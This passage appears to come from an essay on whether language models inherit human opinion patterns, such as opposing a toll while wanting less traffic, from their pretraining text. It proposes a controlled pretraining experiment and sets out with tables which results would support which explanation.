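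A study of a means-ends gap could vary the things that ordinarily lead people to oppose a policy. A driver who opposes a $9 toll because of the cost should mind a $2 toll less, and one who doubts that the toll works should change her mind if she sees convincing evidence. A model pays no toll, and if its opposition comes from having read many complaints about tolls, the price might make no difference to it. But people may complain more angrily about expensive tolls, in which case the model would respond to the price as the driver does, but for a different reason. Matching responses are therefore weaker evidence than mismatches, as Sun and colleagues also point out.

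Solution aversion is a clear case where the causes would differ between people and models. People who show it doubt a problem because they don't want the remedy. A model could give the same answers without disliking anything, just because it learned that texts hostile to carbon taxes also tend to express doubt about global warming.

### The missing experiment

The best test of the inheritance argument would be to change the pretraining text and see whether the gap changes. Researchers would pretrain two sets of models in the same way, except that only one set's pretraining text would contain the gap. They would then test both sets before and after the same finetuning.

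Simply deleting every passage in which somebody wants less traffic but opposes a toll would not be enough. It would also make opposition to tolls rarer, so the models might become more favourable to tolls for that reason alone. The two sets of text should express each opinion equally often and differ only in how the opinions go together. With 100 passages, that could look like this:

| Opinions in the passage | Text without the gap | Text with the gap |
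|---|---|---|
| Wants less traffic, supports the toll | 50 | 25 |
| Wants less traffic, opposes the toll | 0 | 25 |
| Doesn't mind traffic, supports the toll (perhaps for the revenue) | 0 | 25 |
| Doesn't mind traffic, opposes the toll | 50 | 25 |

In both versions, half the passages are in favour of less traffic and half are in favour of the toll. If models trained on the second version more often give answers that favour less traffic but oppose the toll, they must have learned the combination itself.

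The researchers would need several training runs of each kind, because chance affected the scores so much in the experiment with swapped data. They would need a test that suits base models, such as having them continue a letter to a newspaper from someone who is tired of traffic jams. They should also include goals and policies that the altered passages never mention, because a model that has a gap only about tolls has learned a common opinion about tolls, while one that also wants cleaner rivers but opposes a charge on polluters may have learned a more general habit.

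Different explanations predict different results:

| Gap before finetuning | Gap after finetuning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only in models that read the gap | Only in models that read the gap | The models inherited it from the text |
| Only in models that read the gap | In neither set | Pretraining created it and finetuning removed it |
| In neither set | Only in models that read the gap | Pretraining created a hidden tendency and finetuning brought it out |
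| In neither set | In both sets | Finetuning created it |
| In both sets | In both sets | Something else that the models share, such as text on other topics |

Even the first result would not show whether the fourth premise is true, because a model can learn a pattern of answers from people without sharing their reasons for it.

Itzhak and colleagues considered an experiment of this kind, pretraining the same model on different text and then finetuning each version on identical data, but they judged it too costly to run. Zhu and colleagues came closest in method because they controlled all of their model's training data, but they studied gambles and did no finetuning. Cheung, Sun and their colleagues all used models that others had pretrained. Another group may have run the experiment since.

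The cost of pretraining depends on the size of the model. Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic model had about 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 7 billion for OLMo, and pretraining a few dozen models as small as theirs would be cheap. But such a small model might not learn enough about traffic and taxes to have anything like an opinion about a toll. Researchers could begin with invented goals and policies in very simple language, and move to larger models only if the training text makes a difference.
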